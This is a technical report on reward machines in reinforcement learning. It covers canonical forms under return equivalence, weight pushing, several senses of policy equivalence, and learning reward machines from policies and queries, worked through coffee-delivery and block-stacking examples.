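One machine has infinitely many shaped versions, so return-equivalent machines can be hard to recognise. A *canonical form* picks one machine from each equivalence class. The construction below was worked out for this report, although its main idea comes from weighted automata. R_u(w) denotes the return on w when the machine starts at node u.

1. Choose one infinite label sequence z, for example n forever, and let Φ(u) = R_u(z).
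2. Shape the machine with this Φ.
3. Delete unreachable nodes and merge reward-equivalent ones.
4. Unless all rewards are 0, divide them by the largest absolute reward.

Step 1 is easy to compute because each node has one successor on n. Repeating n from any node therefore eventually leads into a cycle, and the return around a cycle is a geometric series.

In the shaped coffee-then-office machine, the coffee node gives a reward of −0.05 on every n, so its return when n repeats forever is −0.05/(1 − 0.9) = −0.5. The other two nodes have return 0. Shaping with these values recovers the original machine, because the reward for picking up coffee becomes 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, the reward for waiting becomes −0.05 − 0.45 + 0.5 = 0, and the reward for delivery becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

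In the pay-later machine, g₀ has value 0 and g₁ has value 10/9. After shaping, both nodes give reward 1 on a and 0 on b and n, so merging them gives the coffee-only machine.

To see why this always works, suppose that the returns from two nodes u and v differ by a constant on all sequences. Shaping subtracts Φ(u) from every return from u, so the shaped return is

R′_u(w) = R_u(w) − R_u(z).

A constant difference between R_u and R_v drops out, which leaves R′_u = R′_v. The shaped return on z is now 0 from every node, so the reward for a label ℓ is simply the return on ℓ followed by z:

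ρ′(u, ℓ) = R′_u(ℓz).

So u and v give the same reward on every label. Their successors also have equal shaped returns, since at the successor of u, γR′(w) equals R′_u(ℓw) − ρ′(u, ℓ), and the same holds for v. The same argument applies at the successors, so u and v give the same rewards on every sequence, and step 3 merges them. Conversely, nodes that merge have equal shaped returns, so their original returns differ by a constant.

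The same argument works across two machines. If G_B = c · G_A + k, the shaped rewards of B are exactly c times those of A on every sequence, and step 4 removes the factor. Return-equivalent machines therefore have the same canonical form up to renaming. Conversely, machines with the same canonical form are return-equivalent, because every step of the construction preserves return equivalence. Comparing canonical forms is therefore a test for return equivalence, and it takes little more computation than ordinary minimisation. The test needs exact fractions, since a rounding error can prevent two equal nodes from being merged.

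No machine B that is return-equivalent to A has fewer nodes than A's canonical form. If two prefixes lead to the same node of B, then B has the same returns after both, so A's returns after them differ only by a constant. The canonical form therefore uses one node for both prefixes. The smallest machine is not unique. The original and the shaped coffee-then-office machines both have three nodes, and neither is a renaming of the other.

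Jenner and colleagues define a different canonical form for ordinary reward functions. They treat reward as a flow through the graph of states and prove that each shaping class contains exactly one reward function whose discounted inflow equals its outflow at every state. This function also has the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards in its class, for a chosen set of weights. Their method works on a fixed graph and doesn't always give equivalent nodes the same rewards. Applied to the pay-later machine with equal weights, it gives a reward of about 0.16 for a at g₀ and 0.62 at g₁, so the two nodes would not merge. A fixed sequence z avoids this because it uses only the returns from a node, not the transitions into it.

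### The precedent: weight pushing

A *weighted automaton* attaches a weight to each transition and combines the weights along a path, for instance by adding them. Mohri's *Weighted Automata Algorithms* notes that researchers devised several of the main algorithms for these automata, including minimisation, quite recently and partly for speech recognition. Eisner's *Simpler and More General Minimization for Weighted Finite-State Automata* explains that Mohri's strategy first *pushes* weights towards the start of each path, then minimises the automaton as if each pair of letter and weight were a single letter.

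LRDE's manual page *automaton.push_weights* uses a four-state example from Mohri. Transitions on the letters e and f have weights 0 and 1 from state 1, and 4 and 5 from state 2. Pushing moves 4 from each of state 2's outgoing transitions to its incoming ones, whose weights rise from 0 and 1 to 4 and 5. Every path keeps its total weight, but states 1 and 2 now have the same outgoing transitions and can merge. Without pushing, minimisation leaves all four states.

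Hanneforth, Maletti and Quernheim (2013), in *Pushing for weighted tree automata*, call two states equivalent if they behave alike in every context up to an invertible constant factor. They multiply weights, so this factor corresponds to the constant difference between two nodes' returns. The later version (2017) likewise uses pushing to obtain a canonical automaton that unweighted minimisation can then reduce.

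Eisner generalises the strategy by letting the user supply the rule for how much to push back from each state. The main requirement, in terms of addition, is that the amount rises by k whenever all the state's outputs rise by k. The return on a fixed sequence meets this requirement, as does the lowest cost from a state, which Mohri uses for path costs. The highest return from a node would also meet it.

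Unlike in these automata, a reward in a reward machine shrinks by the factor γ when it moves one step earlier, and runs are infinite, so there are no final weights. Pushing usually leaves an initial weight at an automaton's start state so that the automaton still computes exactly the same function. A reward machine has no place for an initial reward, so shaping drops the amount Φ(start node), which return equivalence allows.

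Mohri proved that the smallest automaton is unique except for where the weights sit along its paths, as with return equivalence. Eisner shows that this fails for some kinds of weight. In one number system, 6 is both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be factored further. As a result, state 2 in his example can merge with state 1 or state 3, but all three can't merge. Finding the smallest number of states is NP-complete for weights in general. Rewards avoid the problem because one real number can always be subtracted from another.

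### Agreement in every environment

For a fixed discount, two reward machines are return-equivalent if and only if they have the same set of optimal policies in every labelled environment whose runs never end. The proof uses known ideas, but this statement for reward machines was worked out for this report.

If G_B = c · G_A + k on every sequence, with c > 0, then averaging over trajectories gives J_B(π) = c · J_A(π) + k for every policy π, so the same policies maximise J_A and J_B.

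For the other direction, we build environments with a single choice. At the start state, the agent picks one of two moves. Each move leads at random to one of finitely many chains of states, where every state has only one move. Each chain ends in a loop, so it produces a label sequence that eventually repeats. The agent is therefore choosing between two *lotteries* over label sequences, and we can build any two finite lotteries over eventually repeating sequences this way. The better lottery has the higher expected return, so if A and B always have the same optimal policies, they rank all these lotteries in the same order.

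John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that two utility functions with the same ranking of lotteries differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Here the return is the utility, and the argument is short. If G_A gives the same return to every sequence, A is indifferent between all lotteries, so B is too, and both returns are constant. Otherwise choose sequences x and y with G_A(x) > G_A(y). Since B ranks them the same way, there are a c > 0 and a k for which c · G_A + k equals G_B on both. Now take a third sequence w with a return between those of x and y. For some probability p, machine A is indifferent between w and the lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise:

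G_A(w) = p · G_A(x) + (1 − p) · G_A(y).

B must be indifferent too, so the same equation holds for G_B with the same p, which gives G_B(w) = c · G_A(w) + k. If w lies outside the range between x and y, then either x or y lies between the other two, and the same calculation applies with that one in the middle.

This covers the eventually repeating sequences. Any other sequence w is the limit, as T grows, of the sequences that keep its first T labels and then repeat n forever. Replacing the later labels changes returns by at most a constant multiple of γᵀ, so the equation holds for w as well.

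The proof also shows how to separate two machines that are not return-equivalent. One such pair is the coffee-then-office machine and a copy with a one-off bonus of 0.5 for the first a. A choice between two moves separates them. The first move always produces "a, then n forever". The second produces "a, b, then n forever" with probability 0.1 and "n forever" otherwise.

| Machine | Certain coffee, no office | 10% chance of coffee and office |
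|---|---|---|
| Coffee-then-office | 0 | 0.09 |
| With one-off bonus | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The two machines make opposite moves optimal.

Two reward machines can have the same optimal policies in every deterministic environment but different ones when chance is involved. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1, 2 or 0 when the first label is a, b or n, another gives 1, 3 or 0, and neither gives any reward afterwards. Both rank all label sequences the same way, so their optimal policies match in every deterministic environment. But if the agent must choose between a certain a and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of b and a 60 per cent chance of n, the gamble is worth 0.8 under the first machine and 1.2 under the second. Since a is worth 1 under both, the optimal choice is a under the first machine and the gamble under the second.

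There is an exception if "sharing optimal policies" means only that some policy is optimal under both machines. A machine whose return is the same on every sequence makes every policy optimal, so it shares an optimal policy with every other machine in every environment. Constant returns are the only exception. If neither machine has a constant return and the two are not return-equivalent, they rank some pair of lotteries in strictly opposite orders, and no policy is optimal for both in the environment that offers a choice between those two lotteries.

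The theorem also depends on the discount. The shaped coffee-then-office machine's rewards of 0.45, −0.05 and 0.5 were calculated for γ = 0.9. If the agent uses γ = 0.5 with the same rewards, "a, then n forever" has a return of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 and "n forever" has a return of 0. The original machine gives both a return of 0, so the two machines are no longer return-equivalent. The pay-later and coffee-only machines remain return-equivalent at every discount, because delaying all rewards by one step only multiplies the return by γ.

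If environments may also end an episode after any step, reward can no longer be moved between steps. The equation G_B = c · G_A + k must then hold for finite sequences too. Comparing a sequence with the same sequence one label longer shows that each of B's rewards after the first step is c times A's. B's first reward is c times A's, plus k.

Ng and colleagues had already shown that potential differences are the only terms one can safely add to a reward function without knowing the environment. Jenner and colleagues prove that this remains true with partial knowledge of the environment, such as knowing that it is a gridworld but not where the walls are. Their proof assumes that, wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them. Both results concern terms that are safe to add to any reward function, whereas return equivalence compares two given machines.

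### The same question for ordinary reward functions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of a reward function can be recovered from unlimited data of different kinds. It assumes a fixed environment and reward functions that depend on a state, an action and the next state. It also requires the potential to be 0 at terminal states, which is Grześ's remedy. The table shows how the reward function can still vary given each of four kinds of data.

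| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of trajectories from the start | Shaping with potential 0 at all start states |
| Noisy comparisons of these trajectories | Shaping with one shared potential at all start states |
| Preferences between lotteries over these trajectories | The same, and multiplication by a positive factor |
| Noisy comparisons of all pieces of trajectories | None on possible transitions |

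In the first three cases, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also undetermined. In the noisy comparisons, a person makes fewer mistakes the further apart two returns are, so the frequency of mistakes determines the size of the gap and therefore the scale of the reward. Comparisons without noise determine only the order of the returns, as do the choices of an agent in a deterministic environment.

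The third row corresponds to return equivalence. A reward machine has a single start node, so the condition on start states holds automatically. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the returns of two reward functions differ by a constant on all possible trajectories from the start exactly when shaping of this kind connects the functions, apart from unreachable transitions. For machines with different graphs, the potential must be defined on pairs of nodes that the two machines reach together, with Φ(u, v) = R_u(w) − R_v(w) for any w. In the coffee-only and pay-later machines, it is 0 at (w₀, g₀) and −10/9 at (w₀, g₁), where the pay-later machine has 10/9 in reward still to give.

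Another of their transformations changes the rewards for individual outcomes without changing the expected reward of a move. If a move produces a or b with equal probability, raising the reward for a by 0.1 and lowering the reward for b by 0.1 leaves its expected reward unchanged, so no optimal policy changes in that environment. If the odds were 60 to 40, the same adjustments would change the expected reward by 0.02. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data determine a reward function only up to such changes, the expected rewards it assigns in a second environment can take any values wherever the transition probabilities differ from the first. Return equivalence excludes these changes because it has to hold for every environment, but two machines that run in only one environment can differ in this way and still make the same policies optimal.

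## Making the same policy optimal in one environment

Return equivalence compares two machines in every environment. Someone whose agent works in a single building may only want to know whether both machines lead to the same behaviour there, which is called *policy equivalence*. Whether two machines are policy equivalent depends on the environment's probabilities as well as its possible label sequences, and on which of several meanings of "the same policy" is used.

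### The policy an outside observer sees

The *prefix tree policy* gives the probability of each action for a state s and a label history h, so it can be compared across machines with different nodes. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) defines it on all pairs (s, h) where some possible trajectory with the labels h ends in s.

With the door open on the five-place map, the domain contains D after the history n, and S and E after the history n, n. It doesn't contain C after n, because every trajectory to C ends in the label a. Each history branches into its possible continuations, so the histories form a tree. Cutting the tree off after l labels gives the *depth-l* prefix tree policy.

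Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a labelled environment if their optimal product policies induce the same prefix tree policy. This definition only works if each machine has exactly one optimal policy. Ordinary optimality doesn't ensure that, because when two actions tie, every mixture of them is optimal. They therefore add a bonus for randomness to the objective:

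J_λ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · [r_{t+1} + λ · H_t], with t running from 0,

where H_t = −Σ π(m) ln π(m) is the *entropy* of the agent's choice at step t. Entropy is 0 if the choice is certain and ln k if the agent picks uniformly among k actions. The weight λ is a fixed positive number. This objective has a unique maximiser, the *entropy-regularised optimum*, which satisfies a softened Bellman equation:

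- q(s, u, m) = expected value of ρ(u, ℓ) + γ · v(s′, u′)
- v(s, u) = λ · ln Σ exp(q(s, u, m)/λ), summing over the actions m
- π(m | s, u) = exp((q(s, u, m) − v(s, u))/λ)

To compute it, we start with v = 0 and apply the first two lines repeatedly until the values converge. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action gets probability 0, so the agent reaches every attainable pair with positive probability. Optimality therefore determines its behaviour at all of them.

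The size of λ strongly affects how the agent behaves. Shehab and colleagues use λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 in their examples. With these settings and the coffee-then-office machine, an agent on the five-place map would head for the coffee machine from S only 7% of the time, because it keeps earning the bonus while it wanders between S, D and E, and stops earning it once it reaches the office. The calculations below use λ = 0.1.

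### Four readings of "the same policy"

Call an action *best* at a pair (s, h) if it maximises the expected return from there, without any bonus. Two machines can then agree in four ways:

- They have the same optimal policies if the same actions are best at every attainable pair.
- They share an optimal policy if, at every attainable pair, at least one action is best under both.
- They have the same entropy-regularised optimum, which is the definition of Shehab and colleagues.
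- They have the same optimal behaviour from the start if the same actions are best at every pair that an optimal agent can reach.

The last reading ignores what the agent would do in situations it never reaches. It holds exactly when the same policies maximise the expected return from the start state, the quantity used to compare policies in the theorem on return equivalence.

The coffee-then-office and office-only machines show that these readings differ. The table gives the value of each move on the map with the door open, for an agent that hasn't yet visited the coffee machine.

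| Agent is at | Move | Coffee-then-office | Office-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | to D | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| D | to S | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | to E | 0.656 | 0.9 |
| E | to D | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| | to O | 0 | 1 |

Both machines make C the best move at S. An optimal agent then goes from C to the office and never enters the corridor, so the two machines have the same optimal behaviour from the start. Their best moves differ at D. Under the coffee-then-office machine, the agent should turn back, which is worth 0.81, because walking on to the office without coffee earns 0. (The 0.656 in the table is for an agent that goes to E and then turns round.) Under the office-only machine, it should walk on, which is worth 0.9, compared with 0.81 for turning back. Neither machine has a tie at D, so no policy is optimal for both in the sense of the second reading.

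Sharing an optimal policy is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. For example, the *zero machine* has one node and never gives a reward. Every policy is optimal under it, so it shares an optimal policy with the coffee-then-office machine and another with the office-only machine, but those two share none with each other. Sharing an optimal policy is also a weak guarantee in practice. If someone replaced the coffee-then-office machine with the zero machine, the old policy would still be optimal, but a policy that never fetches coffee would be optimal too, and a learner could end up with either.

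### Why doubling the rewards changes the regularised optimum

Doubling all rewards doubles the expected return of every policy, so the optimal policies stay the same. The entropy-regularised optimum changes, because the entropy bonus does not double with the rewards. Dividing the new objective by 2 gives the old rewards with an entropy weight of λ/2 instead of λ, so the agent values randomness half as much relative to reward.

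One can see the same thing in the ratio of two probabilities. At any pair,

π(m)/π(m′) = exp((q(m) − q(m′))/λ),

so the agent's preference for the better action depends on the gap in q measured in units of λ. The table shows the effect for λ = 0.1 on the map with the door open.

| Machine | At S, probability of going to C | At D, probability of going back to S |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-then-office | 0.79 | 0.80 |
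| Coffee-then-office, all rewards doubled | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Office-only | 0.58 | 0.35 |

An observer who knows λ can therefore distinguish the first two machines by behaviour alone. Without knowing λ, the observer can't tell a doubled reward from a halved λ. The last row also shows that the regularised optimal policies for the coffee-then-office and office-only machines differ at S, the agent's first decision. Under the office-only machine, a random step into the corridor reduces the return by less, so the agent takes it more often.

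Doubling is harmless only for a machine like the zero machine, under which every policy has the same expected return in the environment.

### What the regularised optimum determines

Suppose machines A and B have the same regularised optimum. Write V_A(s, h) and V_B(s, h) for their softened values, r_A(s, h, m) and r_B(s, h, m) for the expected reward of a move, and Φ = V_A − V_B. The third line of the softened Bellman equation gives λ · ln π = q − v for each machine. The left-hand side is the same for both, so q_A − V_A = q_B − V_B. Writing out q and rearranging gives

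r_A(s, h, m) − r_B(s, h, m) = Φ(s, h) − γ · expected value of Φ(s′, hℓ)

for every move m at every attainable pair. These are potential differences, with a potential that depends on the state and the history. Adding them up along any policy cancels all the terms except the first, so J_A(π) − J_B(π) equals Φ at the start, whatever π is.

Conversely, if the expected returns under A and B differ by the same number for every policy, adding the same entropy bonus to both leaves the same policy optimal. In a given environment, policy equivalence as Shehab and colleagues define it therefore means that every policy's expected return differs by one constant. Whether two machines are equivalent is then the same for every positive λ, even though the optimal policy depends on λ. Two machines with the same regularised optimum also have the same ordinary optimal policies, since the argument works from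 any attainable pair as well as from the start. The reverse implication fails, because doubling every reward preserves the ordinary optimal policies but can change the regularised optimum.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where states and actions may be continuous. If the start distribution and transition probabilities are fixed, the regularised optimal policy determines the rewards up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero. The shaping potential is 0 after the last step, which is the same condition that ensures shaping preserves the optimal policies in episodes that end.

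The equation also gives an exact test for two machines. First, we list the reachable triples of a state, a node of A and a node of B, as in the search for attainable reward equivalence. Then we fix any policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and solve linear equations for its expected return from each triple under both machines. The difference between the two returns is the only possible Φ, so we check whether it satisfies the equation for every move at every triple. If the rewards, probabilities and discount are fractions, the test needs no rounding. To test whether the two machines have the same ordinary optimal policies, we solve both products and compare the sets of best actions at each triple.

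In their lemma on machines with equal mean rewards, Corazza and colleagues write "the same optimal policy" without specifying which of these readings they mean. The machines agree under all four readings because every policy has the same value under both machines.

### A slip that reveals the difference

On the map so far, an ordinary optimal agent never reaches D, so an observer can't tell whether it is optimizing for the coffee-then-office machine or the office-only one. This changes if the move from S to C has a 10% chance of taking the agent to D instead, with the label n.

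Write x for the value at S under the coffee-then-office machine. Trying for C succeeds with probability 0.9, which leads to a pair worth 1, and otherwise leaves the agent at D, where the best it can do is go back to S for 0.9x. So

x = 0.9 · 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.9x = 0.81 + 0.081x,

which gives x = 0.81/0.919 ≈ 0.881. Under the office-only machine, D is worth 0.9 because the agent can walk on to the office, so trying for C is worth 0.81 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.891.

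| Agent is at | Move | Coffee-then-office | Office-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | try for C | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| | to D | 0.714 | 0.81 |
| D | to S | 0.793 | 0.802 |
| | to E | 0.643 | 0.9 |

The best actions have not changed, but the agent now arrives at D in one attempt out of ten. There it turns back under one machine and walks on under the other, so the two machines no longer have the same optimal behaviour from the start. An observer who watches 22 episodes has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one first attempt go wrong, and one such episode is enough to tell the machines apart.

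With the slip, an agent trained on the wrong machine also earns less. An agent trained on the office-only machine earns 0.81 instead of 0.881 under the coffee-then-office rewards, because after a slip it reaches the office without coffee. The opposite mistake loses less, since an agent that always turns back for coffee earns 0.881 instead of 0.891 under the office-only rewards. Without the slip, both agents earn 0.9 under either machine.

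The slip adds no new label sequences, since the agent could already walk from S to D. It also doesn't change the results under the first three readings, because they already covered what the agent would do at D. Only the fourth reading depends on which situations an optimal agent actually reaches.

### One node instead of three

The coffee-only machine has one node instead of three and gives its reward at a different place from the coffee-then-office machine. On this map, with the door open, moving from S to C is worth 1 under the coffee-only machine, and moving from S to D is worth 0.81. From D, moving to S is worth 0.9 and moving to E is worth 0.729. From E, moving to D is worth 0.81 and moving to the office is worth 0. There is only one move from C. The best action is therefore the same under both machines at every place and after every attainable history.

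This is because an agent that enters C always goes straight to the office, so each a is followed by a b one step later. The coffee-only machine therefore rewards the same trips one step earlier, and its return on every trajectory is 1/0.9 times the return under the coffee-then-office machine. This holds with or without the slip, and whether or not the door is open.

Under Shehab and colleagues' definition, however, the factor 1/0.9 makes the two machines inequivalent. With λ = 0.1, the regularised optimum for the coffee-only machine goes to C at S and back to S at D with probability 0.83 each, instead of 0.79 and 0.80. A one-node machine that gives 0.9 for each a instead of 1 removes the factor. Its returns equal those of the coffee-then-office machine on every trajectory, so its regularised optimum is the same. The two machines pass the test above with Φ equal to 1 at C after an a and 0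 everywhere else, since the difference in reward is 0 − 0.9 = 0 − 0.9 · 1 on entering C and 1 − 0 = 1 on leaving it.

The next table collects the verdicts. Each row compares the named machine with the coffee-then-office machine on the map with the door open.

| Compared with coffee-then-office | Same optimal policies | Share one | Same regularised optimum | Same behaviour from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
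| Rewards doubled | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zero machine | no | yes | no | no |
| Office-only | no | no | no | yes |
| Office-only, with the slip | no | no | no | no |
| Coffee-only, 1 for each a | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Coffee-only, 0.9 for each a | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Shehab and colleagues call a machine *minimal* if it has the fewest nodes among all machines that are policy-equivalent to it in the environment. For the coffee-then-office task with the door open, a minimal machine has one node. Getting the rewards right takes two nodes on attainable sequences and three on all sequences.

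Their Lemma 1 gives a lower bound on the number of nodes. If the prefix tree policy chooses different actions in the same state after histories h and h′, those histories lead to different nodes. This follows from the definition, because the policy depends on the history only through the node. On the map, no state needs different actions after different histories, so the lemma doesn't require a second node.

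The lemma's bound isn't always attainable, because the graph must also allow rewards that produce the policy. Suppose an agent enters either a red room or a green room, which produces the label "red" or "green". Each room has a left button and a right button, and pressing one produces the label "left" or "right" and ends the task. The machine gives a reward of 1 for left after red and for right after green. The agent reaches each room by only one history, so the lemma doesn't require any two histories to lead to different nodes. But a machine with a single node has one fixed reward for "left" and one for "right", and would favour the same button in both rooms, so the task needs two nodes. An algorithm that looks for the smallest graph allowed by Lemma 1 must therefore also check that some choice of rewards on that graph produces the observed policy.

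### The same machines in another environment

The coffee-only and coffee-then-office machines stop matching once the agent can leave C and come back. Suppose we add a move from C to S with the label n. Under the coffee-only machine, walking between S and C forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26 from S. At C, going back is worth 0.9 · 5.26 ≈ 4.74 and going to the office is worth 0, so the optimal agent never goes to the office. Under the coffee-then-office machine, going to the office is worth 1 and going back is worth at most 0.81. The optimal actions now differ at the second step of the route, so the match fails under all four readings. A reward of 0.9 for each a instead of 1 lowers the 4.74 to 4.26 but doesn't change these conclusions.

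Here the change to the map made new label sequences possible, but policy equivalence can also fail when only the probabilities change. Suppose the door between E and O sticks, so that it opens with probability p each time the agent tries it. If it doesn't open, the agent stays at E and the step gives the label n. The move from S to C again always succeeds.

Under the office-only machine, trying until the door opens is worth p/(0.1 + 0.9p) at E. Turning round and going past the coffee machine is worth 0.729, so trying the door is better when p is above about 0.21. At D, walking on is better than turning back when E is worth more than 0.9, which happens when p is above about 0.47.

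| Chance that the door opens | Office-only, at D | Office-only, at E | Coffee-then-office, at D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.21 | turn back | turn back | turn back |
| 0.21 to 0.47 | turn back | try the door | turn back |
| above 0.47 | walk on | try the door | turn back |

The two machines have exactly the same optimal policies when the door opens with probability p = 0.1, but not after its hinges are oiled and it opens more often. They are not attainably reward-equivalent for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because the same label sequences are attainable at every such p and the machines give different rewards on one of them, n, n, b. Their entropy-regularised optimal policies also differ at every such p, because their expected returns don't differ by a constant. Ordinary optimal policies can therefore match simply because the numbers happen to make the option on which the machines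 disagree too poor to take under either.

This problem can arise when an agent is trained in simulation. If a designer checks in the simulator that a simpler reward machine gives the same optimal policy, the check covers only the simulator's probabilities. Return equivalence would still hold in the real building, and so would attainable reward equivalence, as long as the building produces no new label sequences.

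### Success and failure in one node

In one example from Shehab and colleagues, the smallest machine merges two nodes that a designer would keep separate. A robot arm moves three coloured blocks among three piles. The blocks have 60 possible configurations, and each of the nine actions is a choice of a pile to pick from and a pile to place on. The robot must build configuration a and then configuration b without passing through a bad configuration d. All other configurations are labelled I, for "intermediate".

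The true machine for this *stack-avoid* task has four nodes, two of which track progress. If the robot succeeds, the machine enters a success node and gives a reward of 1 on every later step. If the robot passes through d, it immediately gets 0.2, and the machine enters a failure node that gives 0 forever. For example, the history a, I, b ends in success, while a, I, d, b ends in failure.

Shehab and colleagues observe that the optimal policy is uniformly random at both nodes. Each future step gives a reward of 1 at the success node and 0 at the failure node, whatever the robot does, so only the entropy bonus depends on its actions. Every configuration has nine actions, and choosing uniformly among them gives the largest possible bonus, λ · ln 9, at each step. An observer therefore sees the same random block-moving after success and after failure.

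With at most three nodes and the policy up to depth 8, their algorithm found a single machine up to renaming, which fits the policy using one node for both success and failure. A richer environment than this set of blocks would not separate the two nodes either, because the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on every label sequence from the success node and 0 from the failure node. These returns differ by a constant, so the canonical form for return equivalence merges the nodes. Giving the success node a potential of 10 adds 0.9 · 10 = 9 to the reward for entering it and lowers its later rewards to 0, the same as the failure node's.

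The resulting three-node machine pays a large sum on success, 0.2 on failure and nothing afterwards. Its return equals the original machine's return on every infinite sequence, so the four-node and three-node machines make the same behaviour optimal in every environment whose runs continue forever. The rewards on the edges still distinguish success from failure, but the robot doesn't need to remember afterwards which one occurred.

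### Would a deeper policy settle it?

With four nodes allowed, the algorithm found more than 1,000 machine graphs that fit the depth-8 policy. Shehab and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the task specification. Lemma 1 shows that a deeper policy can't remove this ambiguity for the success and failure nodes. The lemma separates two histories only if the policy differs after them in some state, but after any successful or failed history the policy is uniform in every state, at any depth.

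Many of the four-node graphs remain at every depth for the same reason. They can be built by splitting the final node of the three-node machine into two copies, f₁ and f₂. Because the algorithm assumes that reading a label twice in a row has the same effect as reading it once, each label can either keep the machine in its current copy, always move it to f₁ or always move it to f₂. With the four labels a, b, d and I, this gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, before counting the different ways into the two copies and the different names for the nodes. The true machine is one of these arrangements, with b leading into one copy and d into the other. All the arrangements fit the policy equally well because both copies induce uniform choice.

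Greater depth can still rule out other candidates, whose graphs put some longer history at the wrong node. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the machine has at most k nodes and the environment has |S| states, histories longer than |S| · k² rule out no further graphs. For 60 states and four nodes, the limit is 960 labels, far more than the 8 they used. But all 81 arrangements remain even at that limit, so the true graph is never the only one left.

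The same task contains an ambiguity that longer histories do resolve. In a version that uses simulated demonstrations to search for a three-node graph, one surviving candidate stays at the node for "a built" when the bad configuration occurs. An agent at that node should still be working towards b, but an agent that has passed through d acts at random. The histories a, I, a and a, I, d, I, a end in the same configuration with different policies, so Lemma 1 separates them and rules out the candidate. A million simulated trajectories of 20 steps weren't enough to rule it out, because an agent that acts at random after d rarely rebuilds configuration a.

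Shehab and colleagues (2026) make a claim that would limit the value of depth much more generally, but it is too strong. They state that a longer history can't eliminate any candidate if it ends in the same true node as the shorter history it extends. In their simpler stacking task, where the order is a, b, c, one wrong candidate returns from the "b built" node to the "a built" node when it reads a, while the true machine stays where it is. A history that reads a after b exposes this mistake, even though it ends in the same true node as the history without the extra a. Whether a longer history can eliminate a candidate therefore depends on where the extra labels take the candidate as well as the true machine.

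The 2026 algorithm stops when all remaining candidates are renamings of one another. They suggest in their conclusion that it could stop earlier if all candidates are policy-equivalent. This is a better remedy for stack-avoid than greater depth, because with four nodes allowed in that task, the remaining candidates would never all be renamings of one another, however much of the policy the algorithm was given.

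## What rewards, queries and demonstrations can identify

How precisely a learner can identify an unknown reward machine depends on the kind of evidence as well as the amount. In stack-avoid, even unlimited observation of the agent's behaviour leaves 81 possible arrangements of the four-node machine. Seeing the rewards would immediately distinguish success from failure.

Suppose the true machine is the coffee-then-office machine, and the learner works on the five-place map with the door open. For each kind of evidence, the table shows the strictest relation that an unlimited amount can establish, and one machine that the learner still can't distinguish from the true one. The evidence in each row also fails to rule out all the machines from the rows above it.

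| Evidence | Relation it can establish | A machine it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for any label sequence the learner chooses | Reward equivalence | The five-node version of the same machine |
| Rewards for the sequences the map can produce | Attainable reward equivalence | Repeat-delivery |
| Action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent, with λ known | Same regularised optimum | Coffee-only, 0.9 for each a |
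| The best actions at every attainable pair | Same optimal policies | Coffee-then-office, rewards doubled |
| The trips of an ordinary optimal agent | Same optimal behaviour from the start | Office-only |

### Asking for the rewards of any sequence

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from answers to queries about it, and Rens and colleagues apply it to reward machines. In a *membership query*, the learner submits a label sequence and receives the sequence of rewards that the true machine gives on it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a machine and receives either "yes" or a *counterexample*, a label sequence on which the two machines give different rewards.

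L* collects the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. An entry is the reward for the last label. For the coffee-then-office machine, the first complete table looks like this:

| Prefix | then a | then b | then n |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, n | 0 | 1 | 0 |

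Prefixes with different rows must lead to different nodes. L* makes one node for each distinct row, so its first hypothesis has two nodes. This hypothesis is the reset machine, which returns to its start node after a delivery and so would reward a second delivery. The equivalence query returns a counterexample such as a, b, a, b, on which the true rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 but the reset machine gives 0, 1, 0, 1.

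A common version of L* then adds the continuation a, b as a fourth column. The reward for the final b is 1 after the empty prefix and 0 after the prefix a, b, so these two prefixes now get separate nodes. The next hypothesis is the coffee-then-office machine.

Two prefixes get different rows only if their futures differ, so a hypothesis never has more nodes than the smallest correct machine. Every counterexample adds at least one node, so if the smallest machine has n nodes, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n, the number of labels and the length of the longest counterexample. L* returns the smallest machine that is reward-equivalent to the target, which is unique up to renaming its nodes. In the "cube" task, one of the tests by Rens and colleagues, a seven-node machine generated the rewards and L* returned an equivalent machine with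 six nodes.

Equivalence queries are unrealistic, since anyone who could answer them would already know the machine. Test sequences can replace them if the learner knows an upper bound on the number of nodes. If two machines with m and n nodes differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 labels. To check the two-node hypothesis against every possible three-node machine, the learner can try all 81 sequences of four labels, including a, b, a, b. Without an upper bound, no finite number of tests is enough, because the true machine could always contain a bonus that only a longer sequence triggers.

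### Acting out the queries

Often the only way to find out the reward for a sequence is to produce that sequence. Rens and colleagues have the agent answer membership queries by acting in the environment. The agent knows the transition probabilities and can return to the start at any time, which also resets the reward machine. It plans its actions using its current state and the number of query labels matched so far, and it starts again as soon as a wrong label occurs.

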